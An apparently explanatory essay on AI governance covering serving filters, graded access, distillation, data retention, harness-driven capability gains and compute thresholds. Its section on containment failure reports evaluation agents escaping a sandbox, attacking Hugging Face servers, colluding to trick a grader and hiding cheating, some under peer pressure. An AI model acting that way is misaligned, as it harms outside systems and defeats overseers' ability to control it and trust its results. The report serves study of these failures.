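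Biologists were affected most, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own testing. People could now ask about lab results or study for an exam. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

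That improvement took about two months. Anthropic argues that starting with a crude filter let everyone else use the model in the meantime, and that the alternative was delaying the release by weeks or months. The argument is reasonable, but the 85 per cent cut also means Anthropic later found a large majority of the original blocks unnecessary.

OpenAI warned of similar problems with Astra. Its checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

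Filters also use computing power. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use takes significant computing power but gives no figure. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an early version of their classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A two-stage design should need less computation, because the larger classifier reads only what the probe has flagged.

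### Vetting people instead of requests

A filter can't distinguish between defenders and attackers who ask for an exploit. Graded access programmes address this by relaxing the filters for people the company has checked. Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 with the cyber filters lifted. It also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones, and it later opened a verification scheme for life scientists. The risk from the same weights can therefore differ for each category of customer.

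The arrangement has lasted beyond one release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes one model with two levels of safeguards, and its *Covered Models* lists another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November.

Vetting fails if the company can't verify the fact that determines who is allowed access. When a US export order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user the same day. The episode showed that a host can withdraw a model worldwide within hours and later restore it.

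Checking someone's identity when they open an account doesn't establish who uses it later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attempted misuse by people who had stolen or misappropriated business customers' credentials. Such theft is hard to detect unless the company monitors traffic for unusual behaviour. Accounts in a graded access programme are presumably the most attractive to steal, because they have fewer filters.

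Serving controls also cover only the traffic that passes through them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. A regulator that inspected only the public service would have missed the more dangerous use of the models.

### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

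Someone who can't steal a model's weights can still copy some of its skills by training another model on a large number of its answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model without permission copies some of its skills but few of its safeguards, because the filters remain on the rival's servers.

Shevlane suggested limiting how many questions each user could ask, but the largest case made public so far shows why that isn't enough. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy anything. A limit of 100 would have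 forced the laboratories to open about 160,000 accounts, but it would also have made the service useless to many paying customers.

The content of a question reveals little about whether someone is collecting answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. A request to fix a bug reads the same whether the answer goes into a program or a training set. A company therefore has to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, similar questions and connections through the same intermediaries. Fable 5 has a classifier for distillation attempts, which sends suspected requests to Opus 4.8. The person collecting the answers then gets them from a weaker model, though they still have some value as training data.

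On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. According to Stout, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection, along with export-controlled Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions. Stout's article, published the next day, cites no account records or test results to support the allegation and includes no reply from Moonshot.

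The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and again from 1 July, so it had been generally available for less than three weeks when Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July. That might be long enough to gather material for a late stage of training, but it is much too short for the allegation to explain how Moonshot built the whole model. Moonshot might have had earlier access through someone else's account, or collected answers from older Claude models. Anthropic's logs could help settle the question.

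If the allegation is true, the failure occurred at Anthropic's API. The company that runs an API sees account creation, payments and patterns of questions long before any regulator could, so Stout thinks it can prevent distillation most cheaply. He also argues that restricting open-weight models would protect AI companies from the consequences of their poor security and give them less reason to improve it.

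Stout is probably right about who can act first, but he may overestimate how much they can see. Anthropic found the 24,000 accounts only after someone had used them to collect millions of answers, and closing the accounts doesn't remove those answers from a rival's training data.

### What a host has to keep

To connect misuse across many accounts, a company has to store what people write. Anthropic announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from customers who use them through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. It reasons that a sophisticated attacker can divide a job into harmless-looking pieces, and that a system cannot connect them if it checks each exchange separately and then discards it.

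Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations, according to its support pages. The change affected organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want these agreements because they hold other people's secrets, and a thief could steal a stored conversation or a court could demand it.

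Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that OpenAI had announced a system the month before for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic's version, developed with more than 100 customers, lets a business store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Eligible customers could have zero data retention on Fable models until the new system was ready.

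This solves much of the privacy problem for a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen password. It works less well if the customer itself misuses the model, because the customer then reviews the evidence against itself. The filters that block requests in real time still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the zero-retention arrangement in response to misuse. But Anthropic may find it harder to investigate patterns that emerge only over weeks and across several customers.

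Anthropic offers customer-controlled storage only to organisations, so an individual who asks a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem still has to trust the company with the record.

### Depending on the host

Whoever can patch or withdraw a model also has power over the people who rely on it. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June and waited almost three weeks for it to return. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer than those who bought directly from Anthropic. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining, in the days after the model came back, that basic biology questions were blocked and coding was more restricted than before.

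Unlike an outage, a safeguard can be invisible to users. At launch, Fable 5 had one that made it less helpful for building frontier AI models, without notifying users. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards. After protests, it made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer mistakes.

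That explanation makes technical sense, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The developers affected were Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic alone decided that their work was risky. Customers had no obvious way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. A regulator would also find it hard to supervise a hidden safeguard unless the company had to disclose it.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. They would gain that say only if governments or independent bodies set the rules that hosts apply. He also doubted that wide access always helps the weak. Anyone can buy handcuffs, for example, but they mostly benefit the police, and employees can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor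 their bosses.

Shevlane's reply is a persuasive argument for public rules on access, but a weaker defence of the current arrangement, in which companies write most of the rules themselves and governments intervene case by case. He also proposed a shared service that would host many developers' models and have experts decide who could use what. It could help universities and small companies that can't afford to build their own controls.

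### Where a host's control ends

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the file themselves. That company can check accounts, filter requests and keep logs just as Anthropic does. But its customers can move to another host that sells the same model with fewer checks, or rent chips and run it privately. Strict filters would cost a careful host some of its business without taking the model away from anyone. A law could require every host in a country to apply the same checks, which would reduce this problem at home and leave foreign hosts and private machines untouched. (Whether the companies that rent out chips should have to notice a private copy is a separate question about compute.)

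People also have good reasons to run models where no host can see what they do. A hospital may not be allowed to send records elsewhere, and a security team may need a model that won't block its work, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. Stout adds that local models may be the only affordable way to give billions of devices protection such as phishing detection. If a government tried to push all use onto monitored servers, people would lose these benefits, and criminals would be the last to comply.

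A host's filters therefore matter most for abilities that no freely available model has. In mid-2026, one such ability was turning crashes into reliable browser exploits, which even Opus 4.8 rarely managed. Once open-weight models catch up on an ability, filtering it mainly prevents a company's own customers from doing what others can do elsewhere. The company then has to decide whether the filter is still useful enough to justify blocking some legitimate requests.

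## How much capability and safety lies outside the weights

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 is much harder to misuse because of the filters around it. Some researchers think safety in general depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model. Others say something similar about capability, because users can get much more out of a model by giving it better software or more computing time. If they are right, rules that apply only to the weights will miss much of what makes a model safe or capable.

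### The same email, harmless or harmful

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on more than the weights. Their first example is a phishing email. A message that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline could come from a colleague or a thief. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the model writing the email never sees. The only way to ensure that a model never writes a phishing email would be to make it refuse to write any emails.

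Narayanan and Kapoor say the same about biology. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or infecting himself, and spread the result. Most of his questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped him. Disinformation doesn't require false statements. They cite research in which true but misleading stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing himself.

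They therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also see some value in defences at the hosting level, because an analyst who reviews hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model assessing a single request. They would therefore require hosts of both open and closed models to monitor and report misuse.

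They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, which they consider worthwhile because it restricts users far less than blocking all emails would. They also limit the argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias.

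The argument works best when an attacker can divide a job into harmless-looking pieces, and is weaker when he wants the model to do the whole job. An agent that picks the victims, writes the emails, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has all the information it needs to recognise a fraud. The attacker can split the work between separate conversations, but then he has to do more of it himself.

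Some of the evidence is also out of date. The essay appears to date from early 2024, and it rates the extra risk from open models that find software flaws as low. That rating is hard to defend now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits.

TNW's opinion piece *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* argues that an auditor can't learn from the weights who used a model, on whose data or under which company's policy. It calls for a small, separate program that approves or refuses every action the model proposes and records the decision.

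### Three ways to add capability without a new model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. As these gains grow, safety tests before release become less informative, because users go on to build systems that the developer didn't test.

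Inference gain comes from using more computation to answer a question. A model can reason for longer, or write many answers and combine the best parts. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by combining answers in this way. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

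Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, a language model connected to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Neither example shows how much the surrounding software added, but ARC Prize has since run a test that measures this.

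Asset gain comes from resources the developer lacks, such as a government's classified pathogen data or its list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research showing that specialised datasets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining computation would. That research covered specialised data in general, and they acknowledge that nobody outside government can easily estimate what secret data would add.

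Some "non-model" gains come from changing the weights. Fine-tuning does this, and it is a common way to add a special dataset to a system. The original developer may not foresee the result, but producing it still requires either the weights or a host that offers fine-tuning. A developer that keeps its weights closed can therefore prevent some non-model gains, but it has much less control over the rest.

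### What extra computation buys

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out what inference gain would mean for policy. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing computation used in training with computation used to answer questions:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using ten times as much computation per answer is worth about five times as much pretraining. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user runs it with 10,000 times the normal computation. That is four tenfold increases, each worth a fivefold increase in pretraining, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This model would fall below that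 threshold but perform like one trained with about 60 times the threshold amount.

The rule is rough because many techniques stop helping after a point. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the normal computation, although when he wrote, developers were quickly raising the amount that models could use well. Extra computation helps most with tasks that take people a long time and with problems whose answers people can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

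Ord also argues that weights become less worth stealing if training computation levels off while inference grows. A thief avoids the cost of training but must still pay to run the model, which could cost far more at the scale of a commercial service. By the same reasoning, open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous. The argument applies to a thief who wants to compete with OpenAI, but much less to one who wants a few successful attacks, since AISI's long attack simulation cost only about $85 a run with Opus 4.6.

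In October 2025, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, estimated how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet that he assumed was its base. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would have done with answers as short as the older model's, credited that improvement to reinforcement learning, and credited the rest to longer reasoning:

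| Test | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, and users pay for the extra length with every question. Ord notes that his straight trend line probably exaggerates the share on the last test. He also had only one pair of models to compare.

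The gain from longer reasoning still depends on the weights, because the model learned to use the extra length through reinforcement learning. Goemans and colleagues say that extra computation did little for earlier models. Most of the value of the computation a user supplies therefore comes from the developer's earlier training.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that a model uses more tokens on a day's work than on a minute's work because the task is larger. Redwood would count a gain as inference scaling only if the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. By that standard, a new model that does longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost has improved through something other than inference scaling.

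### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer moves it needs relative to human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's creators tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at several reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

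| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the better harness and no extra reasoning, Astra beat its best score on the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, costing about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

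OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history, so Sol had to work out each game afresh every turn. When OpenAI changed those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI ran that comparison itself and benefits from a high score, but ARC Prize measured the larger effect on Astra in its own tests.

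It's debatable whether the 37 points Astra lost with the simpler harness were "outside the weights". The same weights produced both scores, so in one sense the harness accounts for the whole difference. But the better harness contained no knowledge of the games. It mainly kept work by the model that the simpler harness discarded, which suggests that the ability was already in the weights and the simpler harness prevented the model from fully using it.

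TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter. Someone testing the model before release with only the Standard harness would therefore have badly underestimated what an ordinary customer could do with it.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what a person with a certain budget could get out of a model in a certain time, instead of looking for the model's absolute maximum ability. They also suggest testing again when someone publishes a better technique. This approach is most useful for hosted models, because the host can still tighten the filters after a worrying result.

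They would also impose duties on companies that build unusually capable systems on other developers' models, and they discuss monitoring by cloud providers. They concede that a regulator would struggle to identify the relevant companies among so many.

### Whether the base model still sets the limit

One objection is that a harness can improve a weak model only to a limited extent, and the ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, so changing the model made an even bigger difference than changing Astra's harness did. Sol's score with the improved settings was also far below Astra's, though the two models played different sets of games.

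On the same benchmark, however, TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. On these games, good software could make up for a weaker model. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a harness built for them may not help much with messier work. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 built full working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, a very large difference for software to close.

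Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that more people will be able to achieve dangerous results as the models available to everyone improve, even if the most capable systems still need the newest weights. Open-weight models have caught up within months, which supports this. They also think complex systems of agents gain more from a better base model than simple tools do. If so, guarding the best weights also limits what the most powerful harnesses can do, at least until an open model catches up.

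### Behaviour that moves into the weights

The boundary between weights and software also shifts over time. Drew Breunig, who runs the company cmpnd.ai, has tracked the system prompts Anthropic publishes for Claude Code. He told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that the prompts get shorter after each new model and then grow again. He thinks Anthropic first corrects unreliable behaviour with an extra instruction, then trains the correction into the next model.

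These corrections can be very specific. Willison quotes an April 2026 instruction that told GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Anyone who has the prompt can read that rule, and OpenAI can delete it in minutes. If OpenAI trained the rule into the weights instead, outsiders would have to infer it from the model's behavior, and removing it would take more training. *Prompt Baking* (2024) describes one way to train a prompt into the weights, by adjusting them until the model behaves without the prompt as it did with it.

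Training can also tie a model to a particular harness. The developer of Pi, an open-source harness, found that models kept acting as though they were running in Claude Code and calling its tools. The programmer Steve Yegge had a similar problem and adapted his own software to the models by adding the names they used. People who build harnesses therefore have less freedom than the separation between software and weights suggests.

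Breunig's evidence for the shift is indirect, because a better model might need fewer instructions even if nobody had trained those instructions into it. Plenty of behaviour is also still set outside the weights. O'Reilly notes that Fable's system prompt repeats one rule about short quotations at least seven times, so training evidently hasn't made the instruction unnecessary. He also cites a report by Datadog, a software-monitoring company, in which system prompts made up 69 per cent of the text that customers' applications sent to models. In a second article by O'Reilly, the software engineer Addy Osmani says the people he works with rewrite the harness constantly, but almost none of them change weights.

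Moving behaviour from the system prompt into the weights would make a regulator's work harder for a closed model, because reading an instruction is much easier than testing for trained behaviour. For an open-weight model it could be an improvement, because trained behaviour comes with the file and the developer's system prompt may not. However, the behaviour may not last, since Baines and colleagues found that a little conflicting fine-tuning can override it.

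### When containment fails

Controls outside the weights sometimes break, and what happens next depends partly on how the model tends to behave. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to limit what a model can reach. Without being told to, the agents got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

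OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several failures in the environment. The sandbox relied on software with undiscovered flaws. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products or the monitors that read models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what it meant.

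The tests also encouraged bad behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of the agents' conduct by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. The agents often tried to hide evidence of cheating from that program, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

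METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on transcripts the company supplied, almost all from a single week. They did not assess its safeguards, so the claims about what those safeguards would have prevented come only from OpenAI.

Some agents read the message board, recognised that others were attacking real systems and refused to take part. Another hesitated for the same reason but carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. The models had evidently learned some limits in training, but pressure from other agents could overcome them.

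OpenAI has since published two measurements that bear on whether the weights or their surroundings matter more. It tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. This strongly supports putting safeguards outside the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the other measurement, which compares models on difficult or impossible tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

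The second result suggests that training can greatly change a model's behavior. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident, while it was training newer models to avoid the same mistakes, so a score of zero may not hold in unfamiliar situations.

The incident weakens the idea that a model's character hardly matters if a separate program checks its actions, because that program has to withstand the model, and OpenAI's sandbox failed to. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about people who misuse models. In this case no user wanted the attack, and the agents had enough context to see that they were going too far, since some of them wrote so in their reasoning.

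OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. People who download the open-source models will choose their own harnesses, and some will run agents with few safeguards or none. Good conduct trained into the weights would be one of the few protections against an agent that attacks a stranger's server when nobody asked it to. It would do little to stop a user who wants the attack, because they can fine-tune it away.

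## Chips and rented computing power

People who download a model can change it freely, but they still need chips to run it. The developer needed far more chips to train it, and a company that serves it to millions of users needs them all day. Many writers on AI governance therefore favour controlling chips, since whoever controls them might be able to influence the weights, the data and the serving software at once.

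Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for governing AI through computing power. They report that the computation used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers sustained the growth mainly by spending more. To build a frontier model, a developer has to own or rent so many chips that they are hard to hide.

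### Why chips are easier to control

Chips did well on all four tests that Sastry and colleagues applied to the inputs to AI. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, enough to make it easy to detect. Owners could still hide some data centres underground or inside other industrial sites, at extra cost. Satellite photographs also don't show whether the machines inside are training a model, answering users or storing a bank's records.

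An owner who notices hackers in a chip cluster can remove them, but hackers who copy a weights file keep the copy. An inspector who counts chips can also look up their memory and how fast they exchange data. Both matter because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together.

Chip supply is concentrated in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues cite figures from 2020 to 2023 in which the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. New factories take years and billions of dollars to build, so buyers can't easily find another supplier if these companies refuse them.

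Governments could also regulate data-centre AI chips without affecting most computing, including phones and laptops. By one estimate, these chips were less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which inspectors track from the mine to the enrichment plant. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that the main group of nuclear exporters controls. But AI chips have a great many uses, unlike highly enriched uranium. A trained model can also be copied out of the data centre as a file, after which tracking the chips that produced it achieves much less.

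### Seeing, steering and stopping

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for control over chips, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. A government can learn something from public information about data centres, and more by requiring companies to report large clusters and training runs. It could also join other governments in an international chip registry. Each chip would get an identifier at the factory, and every seller would report who bought it. An inspector could then ask an owner to produce the chips listed in its name. The registry would show where chips had gone missing, but not what anyone was doing with the rest.

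Allocation means deciding who gets computing power. A government might give cheap access to researchers working on vaccines or cyber defence, or deny chips to a rival country. A more ambitious idea is a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most new AI chips and release them at a chosen pace, somewhat as a central bank manages the supply of money. Another is a shared international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

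Enforcement means using chips to stop people who break the rules. A compute provider could cut off a developer that skipped a required safety test, and chips might someday block certain jobs automatically.

Sastry and colleagues present these as possibilities and disagree about which are desirable. A government that rations computing power could favour its friends or suppress its critics, and expensive chips held in a reserve would become obsolete. Reports on training runs would also attract spies. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend limiting controls to industrial-scale computing, and to harms too large for fines or compensation to remedy adequately.

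### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers already use training computation to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's amended RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

A common way to estimate training computation uses the size of the model and the amount of text:

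operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only those. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which gives about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold.

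An outsider who doesn't know those numbers can instead estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second and that training uses 30 per cent of that. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take about 94 million chip-hours, or 43,000 chips running for 90 days. At the rental price they use, $5.60 per chip-hour, this would cost around $520 million, so no university laboratory or ordinary start-up would reach 10^26 operations by accident.

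The main advantage of a threshold on training computation is that a developer knows roughly how much computation training will use before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The main problem is that computation is only a proxy for ability, and the relationship between them keeps changing.

Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and better chips reduce the cost of that computation. Developers will also become harder to detect if they learn to train efficiently across several smaller data centres. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithms improve by around 400 per cent a year. At that fivefold annual gain, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 4 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even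 the EU's threshold.

Chips still matter at the frontier as algorithms improve, because the leading developers can use better algorithms and more computing power together. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep needing exceptional amounts of computing power as long as scaling continues to produce worthwhile gains. A fixed computing threshold therefore tends to eventually cover companies that are no longer at the frontier, while missing developers that reach a worrying ability with less computing power.

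Reasoning adds to the problem because users can make up for some training computation by using more computation on each answer, as Ord's rule of thumb illustrates. Ball points out that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although these models were plainly at the frontier. Distillation lets a developer copy skills from a model that someone else paid to train. A rule could count the computation a developer uses to generate its own training data, but when the developer collects answers from a rival's model, the rival has done that computation.

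Small models and small modifications can also matter. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, addressed small models by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences. No training threshold would cover a modification as small as the one made by researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

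Some laws therefore set a threshold for company revenue as well as computing power. California imposes some duties on every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but reserves the heaviest, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue figure. This spares small developers, but may also exempt a well-funded developer with little revenue.

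Ball would go further and make the company the main object of regulation. Developers change their models almost weekly, so a rule written for one version soon applies to a different model. A rule for the company could cover its security practices and all its models, including those used only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which is a good argument for this approach. But Goemans and colleagues note that regulating companies works badly for open-weight models and for systems built by many scattered parties. Licences could also protect large companies from competition, or reduce safety to paperwork.

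### Four jobs for compute providers

Most AI developers rent at least some of their computing power, so somebody else's staff maintain the machines and send the bill. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose using these companies as intermediaries, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. They describe four roles and assess how feasible each one was at the time:

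| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' weights, data and algorithms with guards, access controls and separate networks | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not expert state-backed ones |
| Record keeper | Keep records of customers and their usage, and give them to authorities when the law requires it | High, because providers already keep most of these records |
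| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether their usage matches what they declared | Likely for identity and for the size and type of large jobs, but not for the code or data inside them |
| Enforcer | Reduce or cut off a customer's access | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for one particular model |

Suppose a developer must notify the government before training a model above a threshold, and it tells its cloud provider that it is training several smaller models. The provider can check this claim against its own records. If 43,000 chips have worked together for three months, the claim looks doubtful and the provider can ask for an explanation. It would report the developer only if the explanation didn't resolve the doubt, so the government wouldn't need to see every customer's records.

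Providers are not always independent of the developers they would be checking, and the companies with the most computing power are the least likely to rent it from an unrelated provider. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have had close financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both sides of such a partnership profit from fast progress and could agree to underreport. Heim and colleagues would count a company's internal use of computing power like any other use, and add outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

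### What a provider can see

When a provider rents out bare machines, the customer chooses the software and the provider normally can't look at it. But the provider still knows a fair amount:

| Information | Examples | How available it is |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Already collected, though customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Type of chip, number of machines, hours | Already collected and very hard to fake |
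| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Already collected, though customers can disguise it at some cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers collect it, and customers can disguise it |
| Contents | Code, training data, prompts and answers | Not normally available to the provider |

The billing records give an upper limit, since a customer can't have used more computation than its chips could perform in the hours it rented them. The other measurements help to distinguish training from inference. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside world, while a chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its users.

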